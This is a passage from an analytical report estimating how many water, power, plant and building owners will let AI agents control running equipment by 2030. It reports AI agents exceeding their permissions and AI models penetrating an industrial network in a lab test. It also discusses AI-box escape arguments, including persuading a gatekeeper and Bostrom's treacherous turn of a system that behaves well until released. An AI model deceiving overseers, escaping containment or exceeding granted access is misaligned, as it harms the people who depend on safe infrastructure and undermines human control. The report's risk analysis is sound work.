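The agencies sort uses of AI by how close they are to the equipment. Predictive models typically work near sensors and controllers, and language models on the business side, sometimes with data exported from the plant. Six months after the agencies described this division, Honeywell was demonstrating AI agents in a control room. One proof of concept doesn't make the description wrong, but suppliers are clearly trying to move language models closer to the equipment.

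The agencies want limits on active control without a person in the loop, and they want operators and engineers involved in critical decisions. Where AI changes control logic, they suggest adding points at which a person can intervene, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold. Their strictest advice is that owners "almost certainly" should not use language models for safety decisions, because a model can produce a plausible but false answer.

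They prefer designs that only push data out of the plant. They also tell owners to ask suppliers whether AI features can work on site without a constant internet connection, and to keep the ability to switch those features off. Being able to switch them off is important because some industrial devices now come with AI built in. An owner could otherwise acquire an AI system by replacing a broken controller, much as homeowners acquire a remote-control link when they buy an inverter.

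The agencies want any process that uses AI to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. They say owners should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch, and should practise bypassing the AI. Venkatarayalu takes a similar view of Honeywell's agents: "I wouldn't deploy these agents without my control system in place." Fallback to ordinary automation should be easy to maintain because the PLC is already there. Manual fallback is harder to maintain, as at Yokkaichi, because it depends on experienced staff.

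NSA (2025) condenses all this into a short list, which includes using AI only when its benefits clearly outweigh its risks. The document states that following it is voluntary, so an owner faces no inspection or fine for ignoring it. The warnings that American water utilities received about exposed controllers were also voluntary to follow.

### Binding rules

Most of the relevant duties in the EU's AI Act do not apply yet. The Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of such systems will have to manage their risks, keep logs and design them so that people can oversee and stop them. Owners will have to assign competent people to oversee them. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027.

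Much of the AI in infrastructure may fall outside this category. The act's explanatory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. An agent that only picks the cheapest hours to fill the town's water tower might therefore not qualify. But the act's definition also covers components whose failure would endanger people, which could include the same agent if a mistake might leave a hospital without water. Owners will need regulators or courts to settle such cases.

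North American grid standards affect agents through their general rules on access. For example, the login checks that CIP-003-11 adds for low-impact sites should apply to a supplier's agent. These checks verify who is sending a command but not whether the command is sensible, so the standards could keep an unauthorized agent out of a wind farm and still let the owner give its own agent full control.

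### Access that agents take

Agents can also gain access that no owner granted, but those cases belong outside the base rate. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. The models met every objective in eight scenarios, reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes and moved physical equipment within minutes. The test shows that the models have the necessary skill, but not how often they would succeed against a well-defended plant. Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed in 2026 that their agents had exceeded their permissions on other computer systems. Instructing an agent only to read data may not be enough, so owners who want that limit should enforce it with equipment, such as a one-way data device.

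### Agents that defend a plant

If an intruder can reach the controls in 16 minutes, a defender who has to wake an operator for approval may be too late. The need for a fast defence could therefore become one of the strongest arguments for letting AI act without approval. One of Schneider's new agents can already carry out responses to an attack, at least in a demonstration.

*Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a prototype, built by researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, that decides for itself when to intervene against an intruder. The prototype monitors six counts of network traffic and estimates how far the intruder has got. It can then do nothing, or reset one of three supervisory computers, one of two water-tank processes, or everything at once. A reset restarts the target and changes its login details and address,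 which can briefly interrupt the plant.

The choice comes down to a comparison. Restarting is worthwhile when

b × L > K

where b is the estimated probability that an intruder controls the process, L is the loss that a restart would prevent, and K is the cost of the interruption. If a restart costs $5,000 and would prevent a $200,000 loss, the agent should restart the process whenever b is above 2.5 percent. Close to that threshold, about 39 restarts in 40 would interrupt a process that no intruder controlled. This could be the right policy and still be hard for operators to accept, especially if K is larger than the designers thought.

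The prototype was trained by reinforcement learning and is not a language model. It has only seven possible actions, so it resembles the controllers at Yokkaichi and Trane more than an agent with open-ended tools. It has worked only on an emulated network. The researchers collected 40,000 measurements over 14 days. Modelling how traffic depends on the full state of the network would have taken about 100 million measurements, or 95 years at the same rate, so they used a simpler model.

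The best version performed almost as well as a defender that could see everything, but it relied on a description of the attacker's behavior that a real plant would not have. The researchers plan to test it on industrial equipment with a partner. They have left operational safety for later work, which an owner would need before letting such a system restart a real pump.

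## What the cases share, and an estimate for AI agents

Very few owners are known to let a language model run equipment alone, so a forecast has to start from older decisions about remote access. In four of the five sectors with clear evidence, owners came to treat remote control as ordinary. Many owners will therefore probably accept AI agents eventually, but the record is a poor guide to how soon. We estimate below that about 6 percent of owners will let an AI agent act alone on some part of a running process by the end of 2030, with a plausible range of 1 to 20 percent.

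### The cases side by side

| Case | First prominent warning | Remote access ordinary | Main economic reason | Type of rule | Measured reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US water utilities | 2011, about exposed controllers in general | By 2023, probably much earlier | Fewer visits to pumps | Almost entirely voluntary | About 94% of open operator screens secured in seven months |
| North American grid | 2009 | By 2019, at more than half of generation sites | Scattered sites without staff | Mandatory, lighter below thresholds | None published |
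| US nuclear plants | 2002 | Never, for safety systems | Little to save, because operators are always on site | Isolation as a licence condition | Not applicable |
| Solar inverters in Europe | 2024 | By 2023 | Comes with the product | None until Lithuania's law | None published |
| Building controls | 2011 | By 2011, judging by scans | Remote maintenance by contractors | Seldom any | 58% fewer detectable devices after phone calls in Japan, at mixed sites |
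| Factories and process plants | 2011 | Office links by 2011, outside control unclear | Live production data | Mostly voluntary | None published |
| Learned controllers | 2025 | Not yet | Energy savings and scarce operators | Voluntary guidance | None reported |

The dates for ordinary access mark the earliest good evidence, so the practice itself may be years older.

Owners connected equipment to networks when doing so saved site visits or staff. Pumps, wind farms and rooftop panels are unattended most of the time, and remote control became normal for all three. Nuclear plants need operators on site anyway, so they had the least to gain from remote control.

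General warnings achieved much less than a call to the right person, but even after a call, most owners who responded added a login or a private link and kept operating remotely. Lithuania is the exception because its law took away control that suppliers already had, though it is unclear how many plants have complied.

The effect of a rule depended on what it required. Nuclear licences required isolation, and the plants complied, while some power companies split their networks or kept old serial links to limit their compliance work. Keeping the serial links was an exception to the general trend, since those owners turned down a better connection because of its cost.

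Solar inverters are a poor example of access granted "despite warnings", because most buyers accepted remote control before there was much public argument about it. The six largest suppliers had shipped about 257 gigawatts of inverters to Europe by the end of 2023, a year before Lithuania acted.

### How often sectors accepted remote control

Remote access counts as "ordinary" here if people outside a site routinely adjust its equipment and others in the sector see nothing odd in this. By that definition, it is ordinary for water, the grid, inverters and building controls, while the nuclear industry has refused it. Factories don't count either way, because inspectors found links to office networks everywhere but did not establish how many could carry commands. Learned controllers don't count either, because they are cases of AI control, not of remote access.

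Four out of five is 80 percent, but a sample of five is too small to take at face value. A forecaster who had seen three acceptances and no refusals would otherwise have to put the chance of a fourth at 100 percent. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a correction in the eighteenth century, now called the rule of succession. If s of n cases had an outcome, the chance that the next one will have it is

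(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary refusal to the record. For the five sectors, it gives (4 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 5/7, or 71 percent. Other reasonable ways of counting give different answers:

| How the cases are counted | s | n | Chance for the next sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sectors | 4 | 5 | 5/7 = 71% |
| Factories added as an acceptance | 5 | 6 | 6/8 = 75% |
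| Factories added as a refusal | 4 | 6 | 5/8 = 63% |
| Inverters dropped, because the warnings came late | 3 | 4 | 4/6 = 67% |
| Only three independent cases | 2 | 3 | 3/5 = 60% |
| Only two independent cases | 1 | 2 | 2/4 = 50% |
| Three unnoticed refusals added | 4 | 8 | 5/10 = 50% |

These cases are not separate evidence, although the rule treats them that way. Water utilities, building owners and small power producers buy similar controllers and modems, rely on outside contractors and want to avoid site visits. If they count as one case, only three cases remain: remote sites, inverters and nuclear plants. If inverters are just another example of cheap connections to unattended equipment, only two remain.

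With two cases, one each way, the rule's estimate is 50 percent, the same as with no cases at all (where it is (0 + 1) / (0 + 2)). Under the rule's assumptions, five independent cases give a 90 percent probability that the underlying rate is between 42 and 94 percent. With only these two cases, that range widens to between 14 and 86 percent.

That initial 50 percent is an assumption. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, adapted Laplace's rule to forecast artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, the generalised rule lets the forecaster choose the probability of success on the first trial. If f is that probability and the prior still counts as two imaginary cases, the formula becomes (s + 2f) / (n + 2). A forecaster who expected owners to be cautious, starting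 with f at 20 percent, would get 63 percent from five sectors but 35 percent from two cases. Starting with f at 80 percent would give 80 and 65 percent.

The choice of cases also biases the estimate towards acceptance. Many people heard about water utilities because intruders stopped pumps, and scans find only equipment that responds. A sector that kept outsiders away from its controls would produce no attacks, no scan results and few articles. In the 2011 argument over air gaps, the gateway company's employee said many sectors still used them for safety systems, none of which are in the count. Adding three such refusals would lower the estimate from 71 to 50 percent. The nuclear case offsets this bias a little, because it was included as the most likely refusal.

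A forecaster who knows a sector's rules can make a better estimate than the pooled figure. All four sectors without a general isolation requirement accepted remote control, which gives (4 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 83 percent. If the four amount to only two independent cases, the figure is 75 percent. Few owners face a rule that would keep an AI agent off their equipment, so these higher figures are relevant to AI agents. Sixty percent seems a fair starting point, as a compromise between these figures and the 50 percent estimate that allows for unnoticed refusals.

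### What share of controllers strangers can reach

The share of controllers directly exposed to the internet is far smaller. It is also less certain because nobody knows how many controllers exist, so this table combines three published counts of exposed devices with assumed totals for installed controllers.

| Assumed controllers installed | 68,243 exposed (Rodda and Mavroudis) | 134,000 exposed (Censys) | 180,000 exposed (Umbelino) |
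|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1.4% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| 20 million | 0.34% | 0.67% | 0.90% |
| 100 million | 0.07% | 0.13% | 0.18% |

Each figure is the count divided by the total. For example, 134,000 / 20,000,000 = 0.0067, or 0.67 percent. The lowest and highest results differ by a factor of about 50, mostly because of the assumed totals.

The counts could also be too low. In 2020, Dodson and colleagues cited research that found only about half of exposed BACnet devices on that protocol's usual port, and warned that the main scanning services could therefore miss up to half of all exposed controllers. Doubling the largest count to allow for this raises the top figure to 7.2 percent, so direct exposure remains the exception under every assumption.

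This does not contradict the 71 percent, because a sector can run nearly all its remote control over private links. The exposure rate is a better guide to how often access is left open carelessly than to how often it is knowingly accepted. The closest equivalent for AI agents is an agent that can do much more than its owner realised.

### How fast exposure falls

A yearly rate makes declines over different periods comparable:

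yearly fall = 1 − (later count / earlier count)^(1 / years)

| Pressure on owners | Earlier and later counts | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public advisories, exposed Rockwell controllers worldwide | 7,814 to 4,169 | 6.25 years | 9.6% |
| Warnings and new laws, all exposed hosts in Europe | 47,100 to 42,900 | About 1.6 years | 5.7% |
| Federal advisory, then attacks, exposed Rockwell controllers in the US | 3,891 to 2,945 | 114 days | 24% in the period |
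| Contact from EPA and the manufacturer, open US water screens | 304 to fewer than 20 | Seven months | About 94% in the period |

The worldwide count for Rockwell controllers fell from 7,814 to 4,169 over 6.25 years. The ratio is 0.534, and raising it to the power 1/6.25 gives 0.904, a fall of 9.6 percent a year. The length of the European period is based on treating Censys's 2024 average as the figure for the middle of that year.

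The last two rows keep their original time periods because annualizing them would be misleading. A fall of 24 percent in 114 days compounds to 59 percent a year only if owners keep responding at the same pace. In the 2016 email experiment, most of those who acted did so within days, and a second message made no difference.

A large campaign would fall between these extremes. One that reached only the owners of devices outside mobile and consumer networks might cut exposure by about 17 percent. A reasonable range for a whole country under pressure is therefore a cut of 6 to 17 percent a year, though a small group with a cooperative manufacturer can achieve a far larger one.

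These declines were in public exposure, and owners often kept remote control by other means. Owners who regret giving an AI agent too much access will probably also keep the agent but restrict it, for example by restoring an approval step or narrowing the permitted range.

### The old argument about keeping AI in a box

AI-safety researchers had a version of this dispute before language models existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Some people replied that nobody would be foolish enough to give such a system much freedom, and that developers would keep it in a "box", a sealed computer that could affect the world only by talking to carefully trained gatekeepers.

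*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two answers. The first is a prediction that developers will connect their AI to the outside world. A system buried in concrete is safe but useless, and people build AI because they want it to change things. Connecting it makes money, and a company that refuses may lose to a competitor that connects its AI.

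The second answer is that a box would fail even if developers used one. Suppose the AI may talk only to one person, Alice, who carries out its plans for new technology. If Alice cannot understand what the AI is asking her to build, the AI is acting on the world through her. Yudkowsky once played the AI in a private chat and persuaded a volunteer gatekeeper to let it out, even though the volunteer stood to lose $20 by doing so. One game is weak evidence about trained staff, but the argument about Alice doesn't depend on persuasion.

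*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how release might come about gradually. In his scenario, smarter automation causes fewer accidents for years, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Industries come to depend on it, and warnings repeatedly prove wrong. A new system then behaves perfectly in its test environment, so its developers let it out. Bostrom fears that a capable system might behave well only while it is weak, which he calls the treacherous turn.

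The prediction about developers has held up since 2023. Microsoft gave its Bing chatbot live web search in February 2023, and OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to outside services in March. Companies then released agents that use browsers, run code and operate other software, and kept them connected as the models became much more capable. Developers did not believe the chatbots of 2023 were dangerous, and they might still have isolated a system they thought was. But the models improved in small steps, so there was no obvious moment to disconnect them, much as in Bostrom's story.

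If AI developers count as another independent acceptance, the three cases become four and the rule of succession gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67 percent. That probably gives the developers too much weight, because a chatbot company earns money from every connection and doesn't own the pumps that could flood a street.

Industrial experience supports Bostrom's account of how trust grows. Operators at Yokkaichi entered a learned controller's suggestions by hand for six months before their employer let it move valves by itself. According to the IEEE Computer Society, plants plan a similar process for agents, in which operators first review recommendations, then use simulated plants to build enough trust to extend the agent's autonomy in steps. Yokkaichi's owner kept the interlocks and emergency shutdown even after it came to trust the controller.

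The claim that an isolated system must be useless is less convincing. An AI system that receives readings through a nuclear plant's one-way device could advise the engineers without being able to move a valve. Yudkowsky would reply that the engineers are now in Alice's position. That is a serious problem if the system proposes an invention nobody understands, but if it proposes starting to fill a water tower at five metres instead of four, the operator can check the number before typing it in. Limiting the system to advice therefore protects the plant about as well as the operator can judge the advice, and a busy operator may stop checking it.

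### Adjusting the rate for AI agents

The starting figure of 60 percent is for remote access by people and ordinary programs. AI agents differ from these in some ways that raise the chance and others that lower it. Odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, are a convenient way to combine these differences. A 60 percent chance means odds of 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5, and each difference multiplies the odds by some factor. No study supplies these factors, so they are judgements, and readers can substitute their own.

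| Difference from remote access | Multiplier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No new wiring | 1.5 | Many sites already have a link that an agent could use |
| Fleet-wide software updates | 1.3 | One supplier can add an agent for thousands of customers |
| Competition | 1.3 | Owners fear higher costs than their rivals |
| Unreliable agents | 0.6 | A remote operator seldom invents a plausible wrong answer |
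| Liability | 0.8 | An owner may struggle to pass the blame to a supplier |
| Certified safety systems | 0.9 | Changing them means proving their safety again |
| Recent attacks | 0.8 | Owners have seen what outsiders can do with access |

The three upward multipliers multiply to 2.54 and the four downward ones to 0.35. Together they nearly cancel, multiplying the odds by 0.88, from 1.5 to 1.31, a probability of 57 percent. The upward multipliers alone would give 79 percent, and the downward ones alone 34 percent.

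Schneider Electric's *New Study Shows Energy Industry Accelerating Shift Toward Autonomous Operations by 2030* describes a survey of 400 energy and chemicals executives. Of these, 59 percent said that delaying autonomy risked higher operating costs, and 48 percent said it risked lower competitiveness. Only 26 percent named cybersecurity as a barrier, and 25 percent named uncertain regulation. Schneider sells automation, and the survey's wording may have encouraged enthusiastic answers. Still, if attacks were about to stop adoption, more executives would presumably have mentioned security.

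The multiplier for unreliability lowers the estimate most because unreliability is the one clear difference between an agent and a technician with a laptop. Its effect may also shrink fastest as models improve. The multiplier for safety systems is close to 1 because an owner can keep language models out of safety decisions, as nine government agencies advise, and still let an agent run everything else.

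### Ranges for the end of 2030

The estimate covers owners in the United States and Europe in five sectors: water, power generation, process plants, data centres and large commercial buildings. It is the average of the five sectors' shares, because America's 150,000 water providers would otherwise outnumber all the other owners. An owner counts if an AI agent has the stated access to at least one running process, including through a built-in product feature that the owner left on. Learned controllers without a language model don't count, nor do agents that only write control programs for engineers to install.

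An estimated 11 percent of owners will have granted AI agents write access by the end of 2030. This is the 57 percent chance that a sector comes to accept agents, multiplied by the share of owners in an accepting sector who will have granted write access by then, for which 20 percent is a reasonable central guess (0.57 × 0.20 ≈ 0.11). If half of those owners let the agent act alone on something, about 6 percent of all owners will have granted the highest level of access.

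The evidence behind the 20 percent estimate conflicts on how quickly adoption will happen. Honeywell's technology chief expects customers to start switching on autonomous mode between late 2028 and late 2029, which would leave one or two years before the deadline. Ten years after Google announced its learned cooling system, 31 percent of data centre operators said they would let AI control settings, and probably fewer actually do. But remote control spread quickly in inverters when manufacturers included it, and paid licences for Siemens' engineering agent more than tripled in three months.

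The two lower levels need a different basis, because an agent that only reads or advises needs no write access. In a Cisco survey of over 1,000 people who make decisions about operational technology, 61 percent said their organisations had AI in live operations, but only 20 percent called it mature and fully scaled (RCR Wireless, 2026). The survey covers every kind of AI and probably includes few village water systems. By 2030, language-model agents could plausibly be about as widely used as AI of all kinds is now.

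These ranges are original judgements, not published figures, and each should have roughly an 80 percent chance of containing the true share.

| Access level, or higher | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data | 55% of owners | 30–80% |
| Advises a person | 45% | 20–75% |
| Acts after approval | 11% | 3–30% |
| Acts alone | 6% | 1–20% |

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matters most to the last row:

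| Assumption | Low to high | Owners who let an agent act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sector accepts agents | 34% to 79% | 3% to 8% |
| Uptake in accepting sectors by the end of 2030 | 5% to 50% | 1% to 14% |
| Share with write access who drop approval | 25% to 75% | 3% to 9% |

The estimate is most sensitive to the speed of uptake, the assumption for which the history of remote access provides the least evidence. A yearly count of plants where agents can send commands would improve the estimate more than better evidence about the old cases. The final range extends to 20 percent because several assumptions could be wrong in the same direction.

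Withdrawals make little difference by 2030, though they would matter more over a decade. If owners removed 10 percent of agents a year and the average agent had been running for 18 months, the central estimate would fall from 6 to about 5 percent.

Counting controllers instead of owners gives a much smaller share. If the average owner in the last row let an agent run one controller in ten, agents would be acting alone on about 0.6 percent of controllers. There is a more than 95 percent chance that at least one owner will let an agent act alone on a running process by 2030, and Honeywell's trial in Abu Dhabi may already qualify.

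These figures exclude home solar inverters because one manufacturer's update could put an agent in control of millions of them, which would far outnumber the controllers in every other entry.

### Published forecasts

Most published forecasts are about "autonomy", which is vaguer than an agent having write access. Yokogawa (2020) reported that 64 percent of 504 surveyed decision-makers in process industries expected fully autonomous operations in their main business by 2030, and 67 percent expected significant automation of most plant decisions by 2023.

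Yokogawa's 2021 follow-up, *The Acceleration of Industrial Autonomy and Its Impact on Sustainable Manufacturing*, asked respondents what the word meant. Of these, 58 percent chose a system that automates a lot but also assists people and adapts to changing conditions. Only 29 percent chose a self-governing system that needs little or no human intervention. If the same split applied to the 64 percent in the earlier survey, about 19 percent would have been predicting self-governing plants by 2030. This conversion is rough because the two surveys had different respondents, but it lowers the forecast to the top of the range given above for agents that act alone.

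Schneider's figures also need careful reading. Gas Processing News' *Schneider Electric global study shows energy industry ramping up investment* (2026) reports that close to a third of energy and chemicals operations are already fully autonomous, rising to almost 50 percent by 2030. Notes in Schneider Electric's *Global study shows energy industry ramping up investment in autonomous operations* put the industry at "approximately 70% autonomy" today and 80 percent in 2030. The 70 and 80 percent figures come from executives' average ratings of their own companies, 3.52 now and 4.02 hoped for, and match those ratings divided by five. At the 2030 level, people would still oversee and correct the systems, and an executive could give that rating to a plant run entirely by conventional automation.

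Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, expects a misconfigured AI system to shut down critical infrastructure in at least one G20 country by 2028. Its announcement gives no probability or method. The prediction could come true even if adoption is very low, because it requires only one important owner to have given AI real influence over equipment. Gartner's example is a predictive model that misreads electricity demand, which would not need to be a language model.

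Forecasters have been more restrained about harm. In 2023, dschwarz and will_aldred asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether AI would cause an infrastructure disaster before 2025. The community put the chance at 1 percent, and no such disaster happened. This result doesn't test a forecast about access, because most grants of access will never cause a disaster.

In the closest current measurement, Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports that 16.2 percent of respondents were piloting AI agents for operational technology security and 5.0 percent had them in production. Many of those agents probably sort alerts and do not control equipment. If 5 percent have such an agent in production in 2026, reaching 6 percent with an agent acting alone on equipment by 2030 would require substantial but not extraordinary growth. SANS (2026), the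 security training organisation, also scheduled an October session on survey data that included the risks of cloud-connected AI with write-back access, so some owners have presumably already granted such access.

### Delegating a decision

One objection is that a modem carries a person's decision to the pump, while an agent makes the decision itself. Trusting an experienced operator to work from home gives an owner no reason to trust a language model, so a record of modem purchases cannot show that owners would trust one.

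The objection is weak for agents that only read or advise, because a person still decides. It is stronger at the higher levels, but owners have delegated decisions before. Inverter manufacturers can change the output of systems they don't own, outside companies have electronic access to many power stations, and Google and the Yokkaichi plant let machine-learning software choose settings. In each case the owner handed over some decisions to save money or effort.

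Owners have rarely delegated open-ended choices. Only about half as many data centre operators would let AI change equipment configurations as would let it adjust settings within fixed ranges. The 6 percent estimate includes agents confined to a few outputs. For agents that can rewrite control programs or combine many tools without approval, a sensible estimate would be half that, about 3 percent.

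A reader who rejects the analogy could start from the learned controllers alone. This would give a lower figure for 2030, perhaps 1 or 2 percent, because so few plants adopted them in ten years. That figure is inside the range, but it may be too low, since much of the delay came from the engineering each site needed, which a general-purpose agent could reduce.

### Accident and choice

Another fair objection is that much of the exposure was probably accidental, as the changing addresses of some Siemens controllers suggest, whereas someone has to decide to give an agent control of a pump.

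For this reason, the estimate for agents starts from sectors where owners deliberately operate equipment remotely, rather than using the count of exposed devices as the base rate. The phone calls in Japan showed that many owners kept doing so after learning of the danger.

Agent access may also be less deliberate than the objection assumes. A supplier can switch on a feature in an update, or a contractor can install the same connector for every customer, including a tool the agent shouldn't have. Umbelino notes that an integrator who sets up identical controllers at twenty sites repeats any mistake at all twenty. Mistakes in an agent's permissions would be repeated in the same way, and the owners might not notice. In the survey Nozomi Networks sponsored, only 11.9 percent of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity. Grant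 Thornton's *Manufacturing insights* (2026) found that 7 percent of manufacturers had a tested plan for AI incidents.

Responsibility is also often split. TechInformed reports that 43 percent of respondents to Cisco's survey saw limited or no cooperation between the staff who run office computers and those who run plant equipment. At Davis-Besse in 2003, the office staff knew about a warning that the plant's engineers never received. An office team could likewise approve an AI assistant for reports without learning that its connection to the plant also accepts commands.

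Accidental access would make the true number of agents with write access higher than the number owners report. A 2030 survey of what owners have allowed could therefore give a figure of 6 percent, while an inspection of the connectors would give a higher figure.
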